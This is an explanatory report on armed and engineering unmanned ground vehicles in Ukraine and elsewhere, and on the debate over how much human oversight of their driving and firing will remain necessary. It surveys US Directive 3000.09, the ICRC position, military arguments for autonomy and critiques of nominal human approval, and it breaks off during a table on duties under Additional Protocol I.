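# Why human oversight is expected to remain necessary for armed and engineering unmanned ground vehicles

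## The vehicles, how they are controlled, and what human oversight covers

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with no one aboard. A person drives it remotely, its own software drives it, or the two share the driving. Armies use UGVs mostly to carry supplies and bring back the wounded, but some carry machine guns or grenade launchers, and others do engineering work, such as clearing mines, breaking through obstacles and digging. In a January 2026 article in the magazine European Security & Defence, *Is the future of engineering vehicles unmanned?*, Alexey Tarasov forecast that human oversight "will almost certainly remain essential" for engineering vehicles and for armed UGVs.

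Tarasov thinks engineering vehicles will almost certainly be unmanned in the future, with caveats, and he expects their autonomy to increase. He would keep people involved because present technology is limited and engineering work under fire is difficult. He set no date on his forecast that human oversight will remain necessary, and earlier in the same article he said more cautiously that unmanned engineering vehicles will need "a certain level of human oversight", at least at the current stage of technology. That version may no longer be true in ten years. He doesn't specify in either version what the overseer would do. Oversight could mean a soldier approving every burst of fire, or an engineer watching a mine-clearing vehicle and stopping it when it gets stuck, and the engineer might still be needed after the soldier no longer is.

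### Armed vehicles and engineering vehicles

An armed UGV carries a weapon it can fire. The Droid TW 12.7, from the Ukrainian company DevDroid, carries a .50-calibre (12.7 mm) machine gun. In 2025 Ukrainian forces used one to defend a key road intersection against repeated Russian attacks, according to Defense One reporting cited in UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*. Militarnyi's *Italian Army Tests Ukrainian DevDroid Combat UGVs* (2026) reports that the Italian Army has since tested the same vehicle and a version with a lighter 7.62 mm gun. Some armed UGVs carry much heavier weapons. One US Marine Corps battalion has unmanned vehicles that each carry two anti-ship missiles with a range of more than 100 nautical miles.

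The Russian Uran-6 is a remotely operated engineering vehicle that finds and neutralises mines. Russian forces used it in April 2022 to clear mines behind the front, one of the earliest recorded uses of such a system in the war in Ukraine. Israel has an unmanned version of the Caterpillar D9 armoured bulldozer, the "Robdozer", which saw limited use in 2025. Much smaller UGVs do engineering jobs too. Tarasov lists Russian and Ukrainian ones that deliver demolition charges, lay mines and smokescreens, and scout ground for engineers. He also lists a Russian one that dug a trench and laid cable. But as of January 2026 he knew of no medium or heavy unmanned engineering vehicle that had been used in combat in Ukraine for breaching (opening a lane through mines and obstacles for other troops).

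Engineers were among the first soldiers to use ground robots in large numbers. The US Army had 162 unmanned ground vehicles for bomb disposal in Iraq in 2004 and more than 4,000 in 2006.

### The scale of use in Ukraine

Small attack drones now make the roads near the front in Ukraine too dangerous for ordinary trucks, and UGVs have taken over many of their trips. The Ukrainian Defence Ministry counted 203,019 UGV missions between January and November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. Combining that total with the monthly breakdown in LB.ua's *Defence Ministry* (2026) and the October figure from Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, gives these numbers:

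| Period in 2026 | UGV missions |
|---|---|
| January to March | 24,543 |
| April to June | 41,751 |
| July to September | 73,558 |
| October and November | 63,167 |

There were 31,769 missions in November alone. The ministry's monthly count a year earlier was a little over 2,900, according to dev.ua's *The Defense Forces completed over 9,000 missions using NRC in March* (2026), so use grew about elevenfold.

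These figures are weak evidence about armed vehicles, because the ministry describes the missions as logistics and evacuation. Farrell notes that the vast majority of UGV work is simple supply runs, with strikes, minelaying and demining among the rest. Units log each successful mission in Delta, the Ukrainian military's battlefield software, and earn points to buy more equipment. Specialists from Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation body, then verify the entries. Since the totals count successful missions, they don't show how many vehicles set out and never arrived.

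By late August 2026, Ukraine had contracted for more than 22,000 UGVs, almost twice as many as in all of 2025, and units had ordered nearly 1.9 billion hryvnias' worth more with their points. *For first time, Ukraine is tendering ground robots to ministry-set specifications* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the state procurement agency now invites bids for strike vehicles as well as logistics vehicles. Ukraine also has units that specialise in ground attack by robot, such as NC13, whose commander described his tactics in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026). In an attack described in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026), Ukrainian forces advanced with 28 armed UGVs and no infantry, but Russian drones defeated the attack.

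Russia's numbers are harder to establish. Ukraine claims to have hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but the Ukrainian General Staff's own tally since 2022 stood at only 3,213 on 23 November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The smaller figure covers the longer period, so the two probably count different things. Either figure implies that Russia fields UGVs in the thousands.

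### How the operator reaches the vehicle

In remote operation, a person drives the vehicle and works its equipment over a link. Cameras on the vehicle send video to the operator, who may be in a cellar several kilometres away, and the operator's commands travel back to the motors, the gun turret or the dozer blade. Delay matters even when the link works. If the video is half a second old and the vehicle is moving at 10 km/h, the operator is steering by a view from about 1.4 metres behind the vehicle's current position.

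Radio is the simplest link and lets the vehicle move freely within range. However, a UGV's antenna sits close to the ground, where a ridge, a wood or a row of houses can block the signal. An enemy can also jam the signal.

A fibre-optic cable avoids jamming. The vehicle unspools a thin glass fibre behind it as it moves, and the fibre carries video and commands. The operator gets a clear picture and gives off no radio signal for the enemy to locate. But the vehicle can go no further than the length of its fibre, which can snag on debris or break under a passing wheel.

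Relays let an operator control a UGV behind a hill or well beyond direct radio range by passing the signal through a mast, an aerial drone, a satellite or another vehicle. Each relay can also fail or draw fire. Tarasov observes that both armies in Ukraine routinely fly an aerial drone above a working UGV so that someone can see the vehicle from outside. Operating one UGV may therefore occupy more than one person.

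Onboard software takes over part of the operator's work. Its tasks range from keeping the vehicle on a heading or bringing it back along the route it came by to choosing a path across ground that no one has driven before. In October 2026 a Ukrainian National Guard regiment sent an AI-driven UGV 19 km on a supply mission in the Kharkiv sector, the regiment's first autonomous mission of this sort, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). Such trips are still the exception. Tarasov wrote in January 2026 that the vast majority of unmanned systems in combat were remotely operated, and that only a few used AI for limited autonomous work in specific situations.

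American programmes emphasise autonomy, while Ukraine prefers cheap, replaceable vehicles that are often remotely controlled, according to UNITED24 Media. The Pentagon committed over $115 million to UGVs in fiscal 2026. The American company Overland AI won two contracts for autonomous breaching in August and September 2026, together worth over $34 million. Its chief executive, Byron Boots, argues that autonomous systems should be able to finish a mission when cut off from communications, as soldiers are trained to do.

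### Driving itself and firing itself

A vehicle that drives itself may still need a person to approve its shots. Driving software has to find ground that will bear the vehicle, avoid holes and trees, and reach a destination. Firing software has to pick out a person or object, classify it as a target and release the weapon. The two can use different sensors and computers, and a designer can automate either one and leave the other to a person. An army could fit the AI-driven supply vehicle from Kharkiv with a machine gun that fired only on an operator's command, and the vehicle would still drive itself for 19 km.

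A vehicle can also be an autonomous weapon without being able to drive itself. For example, a soldier could drive a gun vehicle to a crossroads by remote control, park it, and switch on software that shoots at whatever it classifies as an enemy.

News reports often call a vehicle "autonomous" without specifying which of these functions the word refers to. In US policy, it refers to firing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that the American categories are based on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

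### Who chooses the target

Those categories come from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A single imaginary UGV can illustrate them. It resembles the Droid, carries a machine gun, and is parked at a bend in a road to stop enemy movement along it.

**Remote operation.** The department defines a remotely operated platform as one under the active control of an operator who is not physically on it. The soldier in the cellar watches the road through the vehicle's camera, notices a truck, decides that it is hostile, then uses the radio link to turn the turret, aim and fire the gun.

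With a **human in the loop**, the machine cannot fire on a target until a person approves it. The directive's nearest term is "semi-autonomous weapon system", a weapon that engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. On the road, the software detects a truck and two people walking behind it, and draws a box round each on the operator's screen. The operator selects the truck, and the gun follows it and fires when it has a good shot. The directive allows software to find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to engage.

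Under the directive, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank. An operator who tells the vehicle to shoot at any armoured vehicle that comes down the road tonight has named only a type of target, so the weapon would count as autonomous under the directive even though a person gave the instruction.

With a **human on the loop**, the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it. The gun selects the truck and opens fire by itself, while the soldier in the cellar watches, ready to press the stop button. The directive's term for this is an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", and the operator must be able to step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Whether the soldier can do so depends on how much time there is. If the gun fires two seconds after it detects the truck, the soldier has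 two seconds to notice that the truck belongs to a farmer and stop the gun.

Once activated, an **autonomous weapon system** "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An armed vehicle of this kind keeps choosing targets and firing at them even if the soldier who switched it on leaves or the screen goes dark.

Phrases such as "human out of the loop" do not appear in the directive's glossary, but the Congressional Research Service matches them to the directive's categories. It uses "human out of the loop" for weapons that need no operator after activation and contrasts these with human-supervised weapons. The directive itself counts operator-supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon system, so adding a stop button does not take a weapon out of the autonomous category.

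The Department of Defense can also treat the same gun differently depending on its target. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The department exempts some uses, including operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles against materiel (equipment, not people). The vehicle on the road could qualify if its only automatic function were to shoot down drones diving at it, under a soldier's supervision. If it also had a mode for firing automatically at infantry, it would need the approvals.

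Directive 3000.09 is relevant to the armed vehicles in Tarasov's forecast but hardly to the engineering vehicles. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, which excludes the Uran-6, or to mines, which seems to exclude a vehicle whose only weapon is the minefield it lays.

### Four jobs of oversight

Choosing targets is only part of what people do for these machines. Human oversight here means any arrangement in which a person authorises, supervises, corrects or stops what the vehicle does, and it consists of four jobs.

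**Authorising force** means deciding that the weapon may be used, against what and under which conditions. The operator may not hold that power and may have to ask a commander who has targeting authority, the power to decide that a particular target may be attacked. Authorisation does not have to be given for each shot. The Congressional Research Service notes that the human judgement the directive requires over the use of force does not mean manual control of the weapon, and that it covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. A commander who switches on the road guard for one stretch of road and three hours of darkness has exercised this broader judgement. How much of this judgement is enough is one of the main points in dispute.

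**Supervising movement and work** means watching where the vehicle goes and whether it is doing its task properly. This is most of what overseeing an engineering vehicle involves. Someone has to check, for instance, that the cleared lane runs where the tanks will drive. The supervisor may be close by. Tarasov suggests that a crewed command vehicle may one day work with one or more unmanned engineering vehicles.

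**Handling failures** means noticing that something has gone wrong and correcting it. The Department of Defense's definition of failure includes software errors, human mistakes, jamming, decoys and unexpected situations. Many failures are more mundane. On 12 November 2026, a photographer near Kramatorsk found members of a Ukrainian mobile fire group helping a UGV that had driven onto sandy ground.

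**Answering for the result** comes afterwards, when someone has to account for why an armed vehicle fired on a truck, or why a lane that an engineering vehicle had supposedly cleared still held a mine. This may require no action while the vehicle is working, but it depends on a record of who decided what.

One soldier with a remotely operated Droid may do nearly all of these jobs alone. As software improves, it may take over some of them before others. For example, a crew whose gun shoots down drones automatically no longer authorises each shot, but still has to go out and dig the vehicle from the sand when it gets stuck.

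## Four positions on how much human control is needed

People who want human oversight of these vehicles disagree about which jobs a person must keep, and even more about why. The Red Cross and many campaigners think it is wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill, however accurately it chooses. Analysts such as Tarasov want people involved because today's machines lose contact and struggle with complicated work. Some American officials and defence researchers think a commander exercises enough control by deciding where and when to send the weapon. Some critics doubt that a soldier who approves a machine's shots has much control.

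The reasons behind these positions matter for a forecast because better software would address complaints that the vehicles are unreliable, but not objections to a machine choosing human targets at all. One person can also hold two of these positions, for example by insisting that a soldier approve every shot at a human being while expecting mine-clearing vehicles to work alone within a few years.

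### A person must approve each attack

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, published a call on its law blog on 3 December 2026 for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The summary of the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) states, "Machines should not decide who lives or dies." Human Rights Watch, which helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, has pressed for a treaty since 2012. Hale's *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" in July 2026 and argued that life-and-death decisions must remain exclusively human.

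Governments that lean this way usually ask for "meaningful human control". According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, 42 states did so in a joint statement in September 2025, and Australia was not among them. Some in the US military also support the idea. Major Jason DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the Department of Defense should adopt meaningful human control of AI.

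A ban on autonomous anti-personnel weapons is narrower than a rule that a person must approve every attack. Under such a ban, the gun vehicle parked at the bend in the road could still shoot down drones by itself, but it would need a soldier's approval before firing at the two people walking behind the truck. It is less clear whether the ban would cover an attack on the truck, because the software would aim at the vehicle but kill the driver.

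In one version of the moral argument for human control, described by the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023), who rejects the argument, a decision to use lethal force requires a combatant to suffer psychologically and to risk sacrifice, and a machine can do neither. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an essay on the ethics of autonomous weapons, focuses more on killing as a system and argues that there are limits to how far people should systematise violence. Systematic violence was a feature of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide. An autonomous weapon makes killing more systematic because nobody has to consider the particular person before it fires.

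Elke Schwarz also distrusts asking only whether a weapon is lawful. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she maintains that responsibility in war remains human, and she would rather ask whether present choices are likely to lead to a more violent future.

Some of these weapons have already killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants, probably the first deaths of this kind. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets. Of the chosen area, he said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that such weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. All of these weapons flew, but an armed UGV could work the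 same way, with software selecting targets in an area chosen by a person.

Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, reaches a similar conclusion from his own mistake. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes how three platoons went onto a high ridgeline in the Khowst mountains one night in August 2009 to hunt enemy fighters in a network of camps. The firefight lasted 27 hours. By daylight the Rangers had taken several casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet (about 2,100 to 3,000 metres). Smoke from a burning ammunition cache drifted up the ridge, and Ramos could hear the unease in his squad leaders' voices.

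About twenty hours in, intercepted radio traffic indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Ramos's snipers, looking through high-powered scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. All his information was consistent, so he trusted his men and authorised them to fire.

They fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos remembers a panicked radio call and immediately telling his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He had air support, good communications and elite soldiers, but he writes, "I still got it wrong."

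Ramos thinks an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. But he would use it only to inform a person's decision, because he thinks ground combat depends on a kind of judgement that software lacks. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Someone at a second-floor window may be hanging out washing or getting ready to shoot. Soldiers work out what such people intend from behaviour and context, whereas software compares patterns of pixels with patterns it has learned. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and others in defence expect more data and computing power to close this gap, but Ramos thinks part of it is not a data problem.

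The firefight fits awkwardly with Ramos's conclusion, because a trained officer, acting in good faith and with several sources in agreement, approved an attack that hit his own side. A system that knew the position of every Ranger might not have fired. The case for a human decision therefore has to rest on Ramos's argument about judgement, which is partly a claim about what software can do. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. Much of his argument would fail if software learned to tell the injured child from the bomb-layer, though the ICRC's principle would still apply.

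Heller objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. That objection has less force against Ramos, who starts from a real soldier who was tired and wrong. In a reply to Heller, Marta Bo disputes the claim that autonomous weapons will achieve unprecedented accuracy compared with humans, and she thinks the contest between humans and machines is a flawed way to frame the question.

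People who hold this position expect the need for a human decision to remain unchanged over the next ten years, whatever the machines can do, but they are much less confident that armies will respect it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz warns that many more people could die without new rules. According to Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, states were due to meet in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026 to discuss what could form the basis of an international instrument. The ICRC blog was still calling for a specific prohibition two weeks later. The principle hardly applies to unarmed engineering vehicles. Nobody in this group would object morally to a Uran-6 clearing mines unsupervised, although any mines it missed could endanger people who later crossed the field.

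### People must supervise while the machines still fail

Tarasov's case for oversight is practical. He gives four reasons why armies have been slow to adopt heavy unmanned engineering vehicles:

- **Vulnerability.** An anti-tank mine can stop an unmanned vehicle just as it stops a crewed one. The unmanned vehicle can also lose its radio link to jamming or lose the connection through its cable.
- **Immature technology.** Tarasov considers land the most complex environment for autonomous systems, and engineering some of the most demanding work on land.
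- **Complex combined-arms tasks.** Engineers often work in hostile conditions and in close coordination with infantry and armour. They need quick judgement and flexibility, which are difficult to automate.
- **Missing doctrine.** Armies still have to develop formal procedures and training for these vehicles, and they need time to absorb experience.

He adds that some commanders may see unproven machines as an unnecessary risk in an operation as difficult as a breach. Most armies have few breaching vehicles, and an enemy who spots a group of them will almost certainly attack it, crewed or not. Heavy unmanned vehicles have therefore mostly stayed on proving grounds. This could slow their progress further, since they can't build the combat record that would reassure commanders without being used in combat.

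Of Tarasov's arguments, only the difficulty of combined-arms work leads directly to human oversight, and it is also his best. If an unmanned vehicle is halfway through a minefield when the tank behind it catches fire, someone has to decide whether to widen the lane, start another or pull back. That decision depends on what the infantry and artillery are doing, and software that is good at ploughing up mines may be unable to make it.

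Tarasov's other reasons support oversight less well. Armies can write the missing doctrine. Immature technology is a reason for supervision now, but not a strong reason to expect it in 2036. Vulnerability to jamming may even be a reason to want less human control, because a vehicle that depends on its operator stops when the link fails. He also extends his forecast to armed UGVs without giving separate reasons for them.

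*Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, describes the capture by Ukrainian robots as a milestone but cautions against over-interpreting it. Most ground robots use wheels or tracks, which are simple, cheap and easy to repair but can't follow infantry over every wall and ditch. Any autonomy they have tends to cover particular tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions that the software has identified, and seldom extends to driving.

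The RAND commentary compares driving on a battlefield with the task facing Waymo's driverless taxis, which were then on London's streets ahead of their public launch. Following traffic laws and more or less consistent road markings is already a huge task, and a battlefield is at least as complex. The vehicle would need a lot of computing power. Putting the computer on board would make the robot more expensive and complicated, while keeping it elsewhere would make the robot depend again on a vulnerable communications link. An onboard computer is particularly unattractive for an army like Ukraine's, which wants ground robots cheap enough to lose.

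These obstacles matter less in the support work that Ukraine's robots mostly do. The RAND commentary notes that remote operation doesn't drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, but the operator survives if the robot is destroyed. It predicts that robots will have their greatest impact in supporting roles "for the foreseeable future", or, as it later puts it, "the immediate future at least", neither of which specifies a date.

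Unmanned ground vehicles show signs of improving. Ground autonomy lagged well behind autonomy in the air for years, but *Ground Robots Are Arriving on the Front Lines* (Hartman, Philips and Panter, 2026) discusses how the gap has started to close. Hartman works for Ondas, a drone company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. A brigade of the US 101st Airborne Division carried out a successful robotic breach during a training exercise, its commander said in *Preparing for the future fight* (Welch, 2026). This is newer than Tarasov's article but doesn't contradict his observation about combat in Ukraine. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the US Army has chosen four companies to build breaching prototypes that can work under fire beyond the operator's line of sight, with an assessment due in early 2027.

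As the vehicles improve, they would probably need less supervision long before they needed none. If each vehicle needed five minutes of human help per hour, one operator could in theory look after twelve. But if the problems arose at random, two or more vehicles would need help at once about a quarter of the time, and a vehicle stuck under fire can't wait long. The army would want a second operator or fewer vehicles. If each vehicle needed only thirty seconds of help per hour, such overlaps would be rare, and one person could watch the whole group.

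On this reasoning, the next ten years should bring fewer interventions and more vehicles per supervisor. These changes should come first to supply runs over familiar ground and much later to breaching under fire. Tarasov, who forecasts that oversight will remain essential, also thinks crewed and uncrewed vehicles may eventually share one network. His forecast is much more likely to hold if it means that someone will be in charge of the group than if it means that someone will be watching each vehicle.

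### A commander's judgement beforehand is enough

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09 in 2023, thinks talk of a human "in the loop" misdescribes how armies already use weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) points out that his colleagues deliberately left the phrase out of the directive. He takes the human judgement that the directive requires to mean that someone makes an informed decision before force is used and is accountable for it.

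Horowitz's examples get progressively harder. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft, normally fires under direct human control. When more threats arrive than a person can handle, the operator switches it to automatic. He sees human judgement at two levels, because a commander has authorised the gun's use and an operator has chosen the mode, even though nobody approves the individual shots.

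He then imagines an air-to-air missile that uses AI to recognise its target after launch, in a place where communications don't work, so nobody can call it back. But a commander has authorised the attack and an operator has fired the missile, as with existing radar-guided missiles. His next example is an uncrewed aircraft sent to find and shoot down enemy bombers in a war zone. The person who sent it is responsible for what it does.

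Horowitz is much more cautious about his last example, an autonomous tank. A tank could meet such a variety of targets and circumstances that he calls it "probably one of the hardest things to create and test". Unless AI advances substantially, he expects it to have extensive human oversight and a limited set of missions. His rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to use responsibly where the battlefield is "cleaner". He also finds it easier to imagine software that accurately attacks ships or planes than software that decides whether a person is a combatant.

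That concession is important for armed UGVs, which operate in the same surroundings as tanks and often target infantry. The best-known American argument against requiring a human in the loop therefore supports Tarasov's forecast for ground vehicles, at least for a while. Horowitz made an exception for substantial advances in AI, but he was writing in May 2025, and that condition may now be closer to being met.

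In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) advises the Pentagon to define what appropriate human judgement means throughout the engagement, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after switching on an autonomous weapon. His framework organises judgement before launch into four parts: certification, authority, restriction and accountability. For the gun vehicle at the bend in the road, an army might test the weapon for that kind of job, name the officer who may switch it on, limit the place, hours and targets, and record who answers for the outcome.

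The US government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control". Horowitz explains that it implies a level of supervision that many precision-guided weapons already fail to meet, and that unguided weapons such as artillery shells fall even further short because nobody can steer them after firing. Other governments' wording is harder to classify. Britain's standard is "appropriate human oversight", but The Cove notes that a related British document also speaks of "meaningful human control". Delegations again disagreed sharply at the Geneva talks in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

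**Jamming** is the most direct military argument for giving unmanned vehicles more autonomy. In *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, write that most unmanned systems become useless once electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts their link to the operator. If a gun needs an operator's approval to fire, an enemy who jams the link can stop it from firing without hitting it. Bondar and Mande want systems that can take a goal and work out how to achieve it, including how to find and strike the target. But they say that nobody has yet fielded a system that does all of this, and that Russia has come closest with an aerial drone called the V2U.

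**Scarce soldiers** are another reason. A typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a small attack drone takes three to six people, according to Bondar and Mande, including a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides on the attack. After trials with two US Army brigades, an official quoted by DefenseScoop said the service needed to "get away from a one-to-one from operator to machine". Bondar and Mande add that putting people near the enemy is expensive even for a rich army. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the search for its two crew members involved 155 aircraft.

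**Speed** can make human approval impossible. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* cites hypersonic missiles, which may arrive seconds after radar detects them, and drone swarms that come faster than anyone can follow. In the article's account, people are left out of these decisions because there isn't time to include them, not because anyone chose to exclude them. This argument is strong for a gun that protects a vehicle from diving drones. It is weaker for a gun that watches a patrol walk up a road for four minutes, and it hardly applies to a bulldozer.

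These separate problems become one large problem when a brigade uses drones in **large numbers**. Colonel Ryan Bell, who commanded the American brigade that carried out the robotic breach, estimates in the U.S. Army's *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation Media Roundtable* that a brigade in sustained combat needs 1,000 to 1,500 attack drones a week, or about 140 to 210 a day. Each strike takes three to six people, so the brigade would need many teams even though one team can fly several missions.

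Two retired American soldiers, Colonel Dave Rowland and Command Sergeant Major Brian Hester, made a related argument for the Modern War Institute at West Point in September 2026. As Oliverio reports it, they think that a single robot changes little, and that autonomy matters once a brigade has enough machines on enough missions to fight differently. Constant surveillance and long-range weapons make large formations easy to find and attack. Rowland and Hester would therefore send autonomous systems ahead of the troops to look for enemy positions, obstacles and usable routes, while others jam, deceive, shoot down drones or carry supplies. The plan does not require the machines to choose human targets. In an Army breaching trial that Oliverio also describes, the anti-drone turret fired only with human authorisation. But a brigade with hundreds of machines could not give each one an operator,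 so the plan would be hard to carry out under any rule that assumes one operator per machine.

Supporters also make a moral case. David Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that well-designed autonomous weapons used by experienced operators can improve the ethical use of force, and that a ban would be counterproductive. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) recommends judging the machines by how they perform under defined conditions, because "a finger on a trigger is not automatically wiser". *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) attributes any gap in accountability for mistakes to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, which would mean that institutions can close it.

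The Small Wars Journal essay also acknowledges failures by automated systems. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of causes that included poor identification, confusing displays, software, and operators' trust in the system. If automation is judged by performance, incidents like these count against it, even in the air, where there is relatively little clutter.

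A commander's judgement also goes out of date. The missile that Horowitz imagines finds its target soon after launch, so the situation will have changed little since the commander assessed it. But a UGV can sit beside a road all night. The commander may know at dusk that civilians have left the village, and a family may come back for its belongings at three in the morning. Tight limits on time and place reduce the problem, but they also reduce the endurance that makes the vehicle useful.

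Bondar and Mande don't go quite as far as Horowitz. They expect people to operate the machines remotely at first and later to move "onto the loop rather than in it", where they supervise and can intervene. Together, these writers predict that over the next ten years people will come to approve whole missions rather than single shots, starting with missiles, aircraft and defensive guns. Armed UGVs that hunt infantry should make this change late. Armies have less reason to hold back with engineering vehicles, because no one has to authorise a weapon.

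### Human approval often gives little control

An operator can approve every shot an armed vehicle fires and still have little influence over what it does. If ten vehicles each put a possible target on one operator's screen every two minutes, the operator has to judge one target every twelve seconds. That may be enough time to confirm that the target is a person, but not to find out what the person is doing there.

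The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* describes this problem from the front line in Ukraine. When there are more targets than any operator can review and engagements move faster than people can react, the conditions that made the safeguard meaningful are gone, but armies can still keep it "in name". The article also criticizes the debate about human control for focusing mostly on what should happen, with little study of what does happen. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 similarly warned that AI may produce targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

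Even with more time, operators may trust the machine too readily (automation bias) or be unable to see how it reached its recommendation, since many AI-enabled weapons are what Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls "black boxes".

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation. A soldier who had two seconds to stop the gun vehicle from shooting a farmer could be blamed in this way, because the record would show that a human was supervising.

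Ramos's firefight fits this account well. He had full authority to refuse and was not simply approving a computer's recommendation, but he had no information that contradicted his snipers, his machine-gunners or the radio intercepts. A person's approval is a useful check when that person has, or can get, information that the system lacks. An operator in a cellar who sees only the vehicle's own camera feed, on which the software has already drawn a box around the target, is in a worse position to provide that check than Ramos was.

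Software may also make the important choice before the operator sees anything. Bondar and Mande argue that the decision to kill is increasingly made by the programs that combine intelligence, assign targets and pick the weapon. They want the American definition of an autonomous weapon to cover such programs. If such a program sends a UGV to a particular house and tells its operator to expect enemy soldiers there, the operator's approval comes at the end of a long process that someone or something else controlled. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), likewise treats the spread of modern AI into more kinds of military operation as more urgent than autonomy itself.

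People who accept this diagnosis can draw opposite conclusions from it. Someone who shares the ICRC's principle may want slower weapons, fewer targets per operator or a ban. Someone who agrees with Horowitz may say that approval of each shot was never the real safeguard, and that armies should focus on testing and the commander's decision. Either way, much depends on the vehicle's designers, because the soldier in the cellar can't add a second camera or lengthen the delay before the gun fires.

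If this position is right, human approval will remain in manuals and official statements over the next ten years but shrink in practice. Tarasov's forecast could then be formally correct while revealing very little about how much control people have. To find out, an army would have to measure what its supervisors change. The refusal rate alone wouldn't be enough, because an operator who accepts 99 targets out of 100 may be careless or may have a very accurate machine. The army would need to include known mistakes in exercises and count how many the operators catch.

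### What would change the balance

The table shows how a "yes" to each of seven questions would affect the four positions, which are labeled *approve each attack*, *supervise while machines fail*, *decide beforehand* and *approval gives little control*.

| Question | A yes strengthens | A yes weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law require a person to approve each attack? | Approve each attack | Decide beforehand |
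| Can a machine tell who may be attacked? | Decide beforehand | Supervise while machines fail; Ramos's argument for approving each attack |
| Can the vehicles cross a battlefield without an operator? | Decide beforehand | Supervise while machines fail |
| Do vehicles that break down or lose their link usually need a person to rescue the mission? | Supervise while machines fail | Decide beforehand |
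| Can engineering vehicles breach and clear mines with little help? | None, as far as weapons are concerned | Supervise while machines fail |
| Do human supervisors catch most of the machine's mistakes? | Approve each attack; supervise while machines fail | Approval gives little control |
| Will rules on human control hold under military pressure? | Approve each attack, as a forecast | Approval gives little control, if armies also keep the rules in practice |

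## Whether law and responsibility require a person to approve each attack

The main rules on attacks in war are in a 1977 treaty, the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually called Additional Protocol I. None of its articles requires a person to approve each shot. Lawyers who think the law requires a person to be closely involved in the decision to fire infer this from rules they believe only a person can apply. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, treats its main rules on precautions as customary law that binds every state.

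### What an attacker must do, and when

| Duty | What it requires | Whom the text names | When the judgement falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) | Attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects | The "Parties to the conflict" | "At all times" |
| Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) | Launch no attack likely to harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage expected | "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" | Before launch |
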